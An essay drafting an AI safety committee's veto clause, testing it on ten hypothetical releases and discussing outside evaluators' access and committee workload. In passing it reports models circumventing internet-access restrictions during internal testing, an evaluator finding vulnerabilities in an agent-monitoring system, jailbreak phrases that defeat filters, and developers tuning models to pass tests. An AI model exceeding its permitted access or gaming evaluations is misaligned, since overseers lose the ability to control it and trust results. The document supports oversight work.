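An AI company could collect better evidence about its own veto. It could record every request for review, how long each answer took and whether the committee changed anything. It could also ask product teams each year which projects they dropped because they were unsure of the rule.

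### What a safety committee could borrow

The double reasonableness test would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model needs review. A competent lawyer could say that the private preview for ten thousand customers is not a public release, and a competent engineer could say that the model is safe enough to try. Both views may be wrong, but a reasonable person could hold either, so the committee would have to let the preview go ahead without review. Experts disagree about the dangers of AI at least as much as tax lawyers disagree about dividends, and management could nearly always find one who supported the launch. Britain can accept such deference because a mistake only costs the Treasury money. The committee should instead judge for itself whether the arrangement defeats the stated purpose of the veto.

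The test would be much better suited to discipline. A manager who opened a preview honestly believing it needed no approval should not lose a bonus if a reasonable person could believe the same. The committee could still suspend the preview. In disciplinary cases, it would also be fair to put the burden of proof on the committee and to judge the manager by the guidance that applied at the time.

A panel would help answer management's objection that the committee is both accuser and judge, but the British timetable would be too slow. HMRC referred the gold scheme on 3 April 2017 and received the opinion fifteen weeks later, on 18 July. Its adjustments had no effect during that time. For a veto, the pause should take effect before the panel gives its opinion, and the panel should report within days. The company could require an opinion before it punishes anyone, as Britain does for advisers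 who enable a scheme, but the committee should be able to suspend access without waiting for one.

The panel's members should not all come from AI developers, for much the reason Murphy gave. The panel would add little protection if management appointed its members or chose its cases. The committee could appoint two or three outsiders with different backgrounds and let either side refer a dispute to the panel.

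The company should also offer advance rulings, which sections 206 to 215 do not. An advance ruling is a binding answer, given before the act, on whether a rule applies. A product manager could describe a planned trial, including the model, the users, the permissions and the end date, and ask whether it needs review. The answer would bind the committee only for the trial described, so a team that later added a tool or another thousand users would have to ask again. The committee should be able to withdraw a ruling if new tests show that the model is more dangerous than expected, but it should not penalise the team for having relied on the ruling.

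Rulings take time, and a committee of part-time directors could not answer fifty requests a week. It could let its staff answer routine requests and publish the answers inside the company. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that once a question has come up often enough, the committee should stop giving rulings on it and write a rule.

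## A draft clause tested on ten releases

A board that wants precise rules backed by a broader standard could adopt something like the clause below. Like the weak clause, it is made up, and no company uses it. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. *Purpose.* The committee reviews a model before outsiders can use it, and before the developer gives it dangerous powers internally, because a dangerous model can do irreversible harm and managers who want to use or launch it are poorly placed to judge its dangers.
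> 2. *External access.* The developer needs the committee's written approval before it gives external access to a model. External access is any arrangement, under any name, that lets someone outside the developer use, copy or modify a model, including by download, interface, preview or licence. An approval covers only the version, form of access, permissions and number of users that it states.
> 3. *Internal use.* The developer also needs approval before it first lets a model change production software, start a training run or work for more than a day without a person checking it. If the developer cannot rule out that a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance, it needs approval for the conditions of any use, including a test. It must monitor all these uses.
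> 4. *Derivative models.* A model made from another by copying, fine-tuning, distillation or combination with other software needs its own approval, unless tests show that it is no more dangerous than a version the committee has approved for the same form of access and permissions.
> 5. *Staged releases.* The committee's staff may approve a trial with up to 1,000 outside users if nobody outside receives the weights. The count includes all users of a model and its derivatives since the committee's last approval, however long the developer waits between steps. A developer with a definite plan to exceed the limit needs the committee's approval before the first step.
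> 6. *Affiliates and licensees.* "The developer" includes its affiliates, and their common parent must sign this clause. Before the developer delivers a model to a licensee, the licensee must agree to seek approval for new uses, to pass that duty on and to stop when the committee tells it to.
> 7. *Avoidance.* If an arrangement escapes or postpones review and defeats the purpose in paragraph 1, the committee may treat it as needing approval. The committee must give written reasons but need not prove a motive. Before it applies this paragraph to anything that a ruling or standing approval covers, it must withdraw that ruling or approval.
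> 8. *Exceptions.* (a) Up to 25 named people from one evaluator, and 100 in all, may study a model for up to six months under a written test plan. They may not use it for their ordinary work or pay for access in any form, and they must send the committee their full findings. The committee may order the developer to give an evaluator this access and may extend any of these limits. (b) The developer may release a change that only reduces a danger. It must notify the committee within 24 hours, and the committee's staff check the change afterwards.
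> 9. *Decisions.* Except under paragraph 8(b), the developer must notify the committee before every act this clause covers. The committee decides whether the clause applies. Staff who report only to the committee answer routine requests within two working days. The committee votes within ten working days of receiving the information it has requested. In an emergency its chair may approve a release for 14 days. Silence is not approval.
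> 10. *Standstill.* Until the committee or its staff answer, nobody may begin or widen the access or use in question. The committee may suspend access that has already begun.
> 11. *Revision.* The committee reviews the numbers and its standing approvals every six months. No change to this clause takes effect without its consent.

### How the parts work

The committee has to apply paragraph 1 whenever it uses paragraph 7, so paragraph 1 is more than a preamble. Paragraph 1 mentions internal use so that management cannot say the committee was meant to worry only about customers.

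The last sentence of paragraph 2 matters as much as the definition. It keeps the forms of access separate, and it means that a committee's approval of a chatbot does not extend to an agent that can spend money.

Paragraph 3 combines a test of permissions with a test of ability. Engineers can check permissions easily, but a list of permissions would have missed the attack on Hugging Face because the models used powers that nobody had given them. They circumvented restrictions on internet access during internal testing, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The test of ability borrows from OpenAI's reason for rating Astra Critical, which was that the model, given suitable tools, could break into well-defended systems "without a person guiding each step".

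Under this second test, the most capable models will need approval before their first evaluation, because a developer cannot know what a model can do until it has evaluated it. The committee can approve a set of evaluation conditions while the model is still training, and one approval can cover all the evaluations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluating the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in that conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack did come from models in testing.

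Paragraph 4 puts the burden of proof on the developer. The words "same form of access" matter because a model that is safe behind the developer's filters may be dangerous once people can download it and remove the filters.

The 1,000-user limit in paragraph 5 restricts what the staff can approve, but it is not a safe harbour for smaller trials. The staff can still send a trial with 40 users to the committee if the model worries them. For paragraph 6, a developer should attach the fuller licence terms and the control-based definition of "affiliate", which presumes control at half ownership.

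The general anti-avoidance rule in paragraph 7 is narrow because it leads only to a review and cannot override an existing ruling without warning.

Management would most likely object to paragraph 9, because the ten days begin only when the committee has its information, and a hostile committee could keep asking for more indefinitely. A small outside panel could hear that complaint, but the standstill should continue while it does. The board would need a separate clause to stop a merger or charter amendment from removing the veto.

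### The ten releases

In the table, "any external access" refers to a one-sentence rule that the committee must approve any external access to a model. A "vote" means a vote of the whole committee. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the committee has not yet approved the model.

| Release | Weak clause | Any external access | Full clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid preview:** 3,000 people at 200 companies buy early access | No vote, because it is not public | Vote | Vote |
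| **Unpaid beta:** 50,000 selected people use the model free | Probably no vote | Vote | Vote |
| **Partner integration:** a partner's app lets a model approved for chat make bank payments | No vote, because the model is not new | Vote | Vote on the new permission |
| **Five-step rollout:** 50 testers first, with a plan to reach five million people | Vote before the last step, at best | Five votes | One vote, before the first step |
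| **Renamed fine-tune:** an approved model, adapted for contracts and no more dangerous | Unclear | Vote | Staff ruling |
| **Distilled model:** a small student that nearly matches an unapproved teacher in cyberattack tests | No vote, because it is not "frontier" | Vote | Vote |
| **Subsidiary's product:** a subsidiary launches the parent's model | Probably no vote | Unclear | Vote |
| **Outside safety evaluation:** six people test a version without safeguards for six weeks | No vote | Vote before testing | Notice only |
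| **Urgent security fix:** a tighter filter for an approved model | No vote | Vote, while the flaw stays open | Notice within a day, then a staff check |
| **Restricted model:** 80 vetted organisations get a model with fewer cyber safeguards | No vote, because it is not public | Vote | One vote on the programme |

The weak clause does not clearly require a vote in time for any of the ten releases. Adopting "any external access" fixes most of these cases, and a board with time for only one amendment should choose it. But it also sends the renamed fine-tune, the evaluation and the fix to the committee, and it does not settle whose acts count, so the parent could argue that a transfer to its own subsidiary gave no outsider access.

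The fine-tune tests whether the clause can let a release through. Under the weak clause, its new name suggests that it is a new model, but its old weights suggest that it isn't. Under paragraph 4, the name is irrelevant, and the developer has to show test results to the staff. The staff should choose the tests and keep some of them secret so that the developer cannot tune the model to pass them.

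The distilled model needs a vote here because it is nearly as good at cyberattacks as its teacher, which the committee has never approved. If it scored below last year's approved model on every dangerous ability, and the developer offered it in the same way, a staff ruling would be enough. The wording "any external access" would require a vote in both cases.

The restricted model is the hardest case of the ten because the restriction is a real safeguard. A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that let outside organisations apply for cyber access. Vetted users are more trustworthy, but they get a more dangerous tool, and so does anyone who steals one of their passwords. The committee should therefore vote on the admission criteria, the security conditions and the maximum number of organisations, and its staff can then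 check admissions. If the committee voted on all 80 organisations, it would spend its time vetting customers, which it has no special skill in doing.

### Evaluators need the model before the vote

Outside tests are some of the best evidence a committee can have. If the clause covered "any external access", the committee would have to vote before outside testers could produce that evidence, so it would either vote twice or vote with less information.

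Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune it. White-box access opens the model completely. They report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and that evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangerous abilities. An evaluator with deep access can use and modify the model, which is external access under any definition.

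Evaluators already have little time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to the January paper, outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. If a committee first took ten business days to approve the evaluation and the launch date stayed the same, an evaluator with 20 days would have ten left, and one with a week would have none. The developer could apply earlier, but models change before launch, so the evaluators might test a version quite unlike the one customers receive.

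Evaluators also need versions that a committee would never approve for the public. They can tell more easily whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack if the developer removes its refusals. According to another commenter under the forum post, METR has publicly said that OpenAI gave it access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release. An exception that covered only versions fit for customers would therefore be of little use.

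This makes security important. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of risk from evaluators' access, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that persists. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders can see, supported their project, but the controls they favour are standard, such as giving each person only the access the job requires and ending it on a fixed date. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues think developers can likely manage the risks with such methods. They base that mostly on evidence from other industries, so a committee should still ask how the evaluator will protect the model.

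### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

During 2026 evaluators began to work inside AI companies. Several of these arrangements would have needed a vote under the wording "any external access", although none involved a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues' September paper on embedded assessments. An unnecessary vote on the employee's access would have delayed that discovery.

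In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) explains in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance.

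A developer might argue that people who work in its offices on its laptops are no longer outsiders. The argument is harmless in METR's case but would be dangerous as a general rule, because a developer could then make a customer's engineers insiders by giving them laptops and desks. Paragraph 2 counts all such people as outsiders, and paragraph 8 makes an exception for evaluators.

OpenAI gave less access. In November it announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of the four, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the participants and decides whether they can have more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's Safety and Security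 Committee will receive its complete findings. That last term is useful to a veto holder because management cannot filter the evidence.

Transluce says that this is not comparable to the employee-like access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what he promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed another of the four assessments, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

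OpenAI may have good security reasons for these limits. But its managers want to use these models, and they are deciding how much evidence outsiders can gather about them, much as they would otherwise decide whether a veto applied. Transluce can take a disagreement about access to the Safety and Security Committee, although its announcement does not say whether the committee can overrule management. Under paragraph 8, the committee itself could order the access.

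### How an evaluation exception can be abused

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 engineers at a bank to use a model that the committee has not approved. The developer calls them "red-teamers", the usual term for people who test a system by attacking it, and asks each to complete a short feedback form every month. SB 53's exception for access whose primary purpose is evaluation might not cover this, but the developer could argue that it does. Paragraph 8 limits number, purpose, payment and duration to prevent that argument.

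**Number.** The bank's 5,000 engineers are far over the clause's limit of 25 people per group. The developer could split them into 200 groups of 25, so the clause also sets a total of 100 people. Real teams are much smaller. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and METR has six at Anthropic. The total should cover a model together with its derivatives, or the developer could make a new fine-tuned copy for every hundred users.

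The clause separates studying a model from using it. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* draws the same distinction. The post lists 14 kinds of outsider who might benefit from the best internal models, including grantmakers, academic laboratories and people who build tools for coordination. Most of them would use the models to speed up their own work. They may have excellent reasons, and the committee may want to approve a programme for them, but this use is deployment, not evaluation. An exception for "safety organisations" would allow all such use without a vote.

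Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is a harder case. It is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The committee could ask who chooses the questions. The work is an evaluation if Goodfire does, but if OpenAI does, Goodfire is closer to a contractor, and the committee can grant a separate approval with the controls it would expect for staff.

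The clause forbids paying the developer for access "in any form", which would include buying some other service at an inflated price, because a person who pays for access is probably a customer. Sometimes the developer pays the evaluator instead. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The money might make Accenture's findings gentler, but it does not make Accenture a customer. A committee should therefore allow such an evaluation but, other things being equal, give its findings less weight than those of an unpaid evaluator such as Transluce.

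**Duration.** Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months fit within the six-month limit. METR's work at Anthropic may not, and the September paper by Charnock and colleagues recommends continuous assessment because models change quickly. A rigid limit would interrupt the kind of evaluation they consider most useful. The committee can extend the period, and can use the extension request to check whether the evaluation is still under way.

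A developer could still invite 90 people from four friendly customers, charge them nothing and write a test plan. If the testers then used the model for ordinary work, they would breach the exception. If they followed the plan but the developer's real aim was to win four contracts, the committee could consider paragraph 7. It might reasonably decide not to act, since a trial with 90 named people who lose access within six months is very different from a launch.

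### The workload of each version

The table assumes a developer has a plausible mix of 60 access events a year and counts how many go to the committee. Each event gives outsiders a new model, a changed model or a new way to use one. The last three columns show what happens under the full clause.

| Kind of event | Events | Votes: weak clause | Votes: any external access | Votes: full clause | Staff rulings or checks | Notice only |
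|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public launches of new frontier models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Previews and betas | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Partners' products | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Steps in two five-step rollouts | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Fine-tunes and small updates | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Distilled models | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subsidiaries' products | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
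| Outside evaluations | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Urgent fixes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Restricted programmes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **5** | **60** | **17** | **30** | **13** |

Assume that four committee members each spend six hours on a vote, for a total of 24 hours, and that the staff spend 40 hours preparing it. Assume also that a staff ruling or check takes five hours and a notice takes half an hour.

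| | Weak clause | Any external access | Full clause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Committee hours | 120 | 1,440 | 408 |
| Hours per member | 30 | 360 | 102 |
| Staff hours | 200 | 2,400 | 837 |

Under "any external access", each member would spend 360 hours a year on votes, or nine full working weeks. Part-time directors are unlikely to do that. If the members had only the 408 hours between them that the full clause requires, each could give each of the 60 votes about 1.7 hours instead of six. The three frontier launches would then get the same hurried reading as a fine-tune for contracts, which is a more serious problem than the hours.

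The result depends mainly on the 20 fine-tunes and updates. If ten of them, rather than two, proved more dangerous than the approved version, the committee would hold 25 votes and need 600 hours. Voting once on the internal use of each new model, at four models a year, would add another 96 hours.

Forty staff hours are enough to read other people's tests but not to run new ones. METR's autumn study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. METR was not reviewing a launch, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the committee wanted work of that depth on each of its three frontier launches, it would need about 3,300 hours, almost four times the staff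 hours that the full clause otherwise requires. It could probably manage this for three launches, with outside evaluators doing most of the work, but not for 60 events.

### Routine approvals and delayed fixes

Even under the full clause, the staff would answer 18 requests about harmless fine-tunes and updates, which would take 90 hours. Once the staff have seen enough of these requests, the committee can issue a standing approval that lets the developer release a fine-tune for document work without asking, provided that it adds no tools, removes no safeguards and passes the agreed tests. The staff could then read 16 notices and check two releases in full, which would take 18 hours. The saving depends on defining the category by what the model can do, because a developer could describe almost any office agent as a document tool.

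A committee that has approved 20 updates in a row without conditions should be careful about what it infers from that record. The category may be safe, or the members may have stopped reading. Asking an outside evaluator to test one or two of the approved updates would help the committee tell which.

Developers need a faster way to install fixes than standing approvals provide. Suppose a user discovers a phrase that makes an approved model ignore its filter. If the committee took ten working days to approve a better filter, anyone who learned the phrase could use it for two weeks. Paragraph 8 lets the developer install the better filter at once. A filter can also block legitimate work. Under *Model access for third-parties*, researchers complained that Anthropic's safeguards were interfering with their safety research. Such complaints are a reason to adjust the filter later, but not to delay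 installing it.

The developer may instead have to retrain the model to fix the flaw. Retraining can change other abilities, so the developer could not be confident that the new version "does nothing except reduce a danger". In this case, the chair can use the emergency power to approve the new version for 14 days while the staff test it. If the same update includes a new payment tool, the tool has to wait, since otherwise developers could attach a security fix to any launch they feared would be vetoed. A developer never needs approval to withdraw a model.

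### Disputes over meaning

The clause replaces "public", "release" and "frontier" with narrower terms, but people will argue about the new ones too. "No more dangerous" depends on which tests count. People could also disagree about whether a sales forecast is a "definite plan", or whether an evaluator who uses a model to write up its findings is using it for "ordinary work".

Advance rulings can settle many of these questions with little effort. Suppose a product manager asks whether staff approval is enough for a trial with 400 hospital workers. The staff might answer that it is, unless the hospital group has already agreed to buy the product for its other 30,000 employees. In that case there is a definite plan, and the committee must vote. The next manager with a similar contract can look up that answer. A product team that disagrees with a ruling can ask the committee to reconsider it,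 but the standstill continues in the meantime.

Some terms will become outdated, however clear the rulings are. Working for a day without a person checking is a sensible sign of high stakes only while few models do it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, in the November assessment, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the rate, a clause would age as much in six months as it once did in a year, so paragraph 11 does not rely on an annual review.

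Frequent revision also gives management more chances to ask for looser limits, often with a launch approaching. The committee could refuse to apply a looser limit to any model the developer has already submitted for approval. It should also tighten a limit when the notices show releases clustering just below it. If six trials in a row had between 950 and 1,000 users, the staff should find out whether the product teams needed that many people or planned around the limit.
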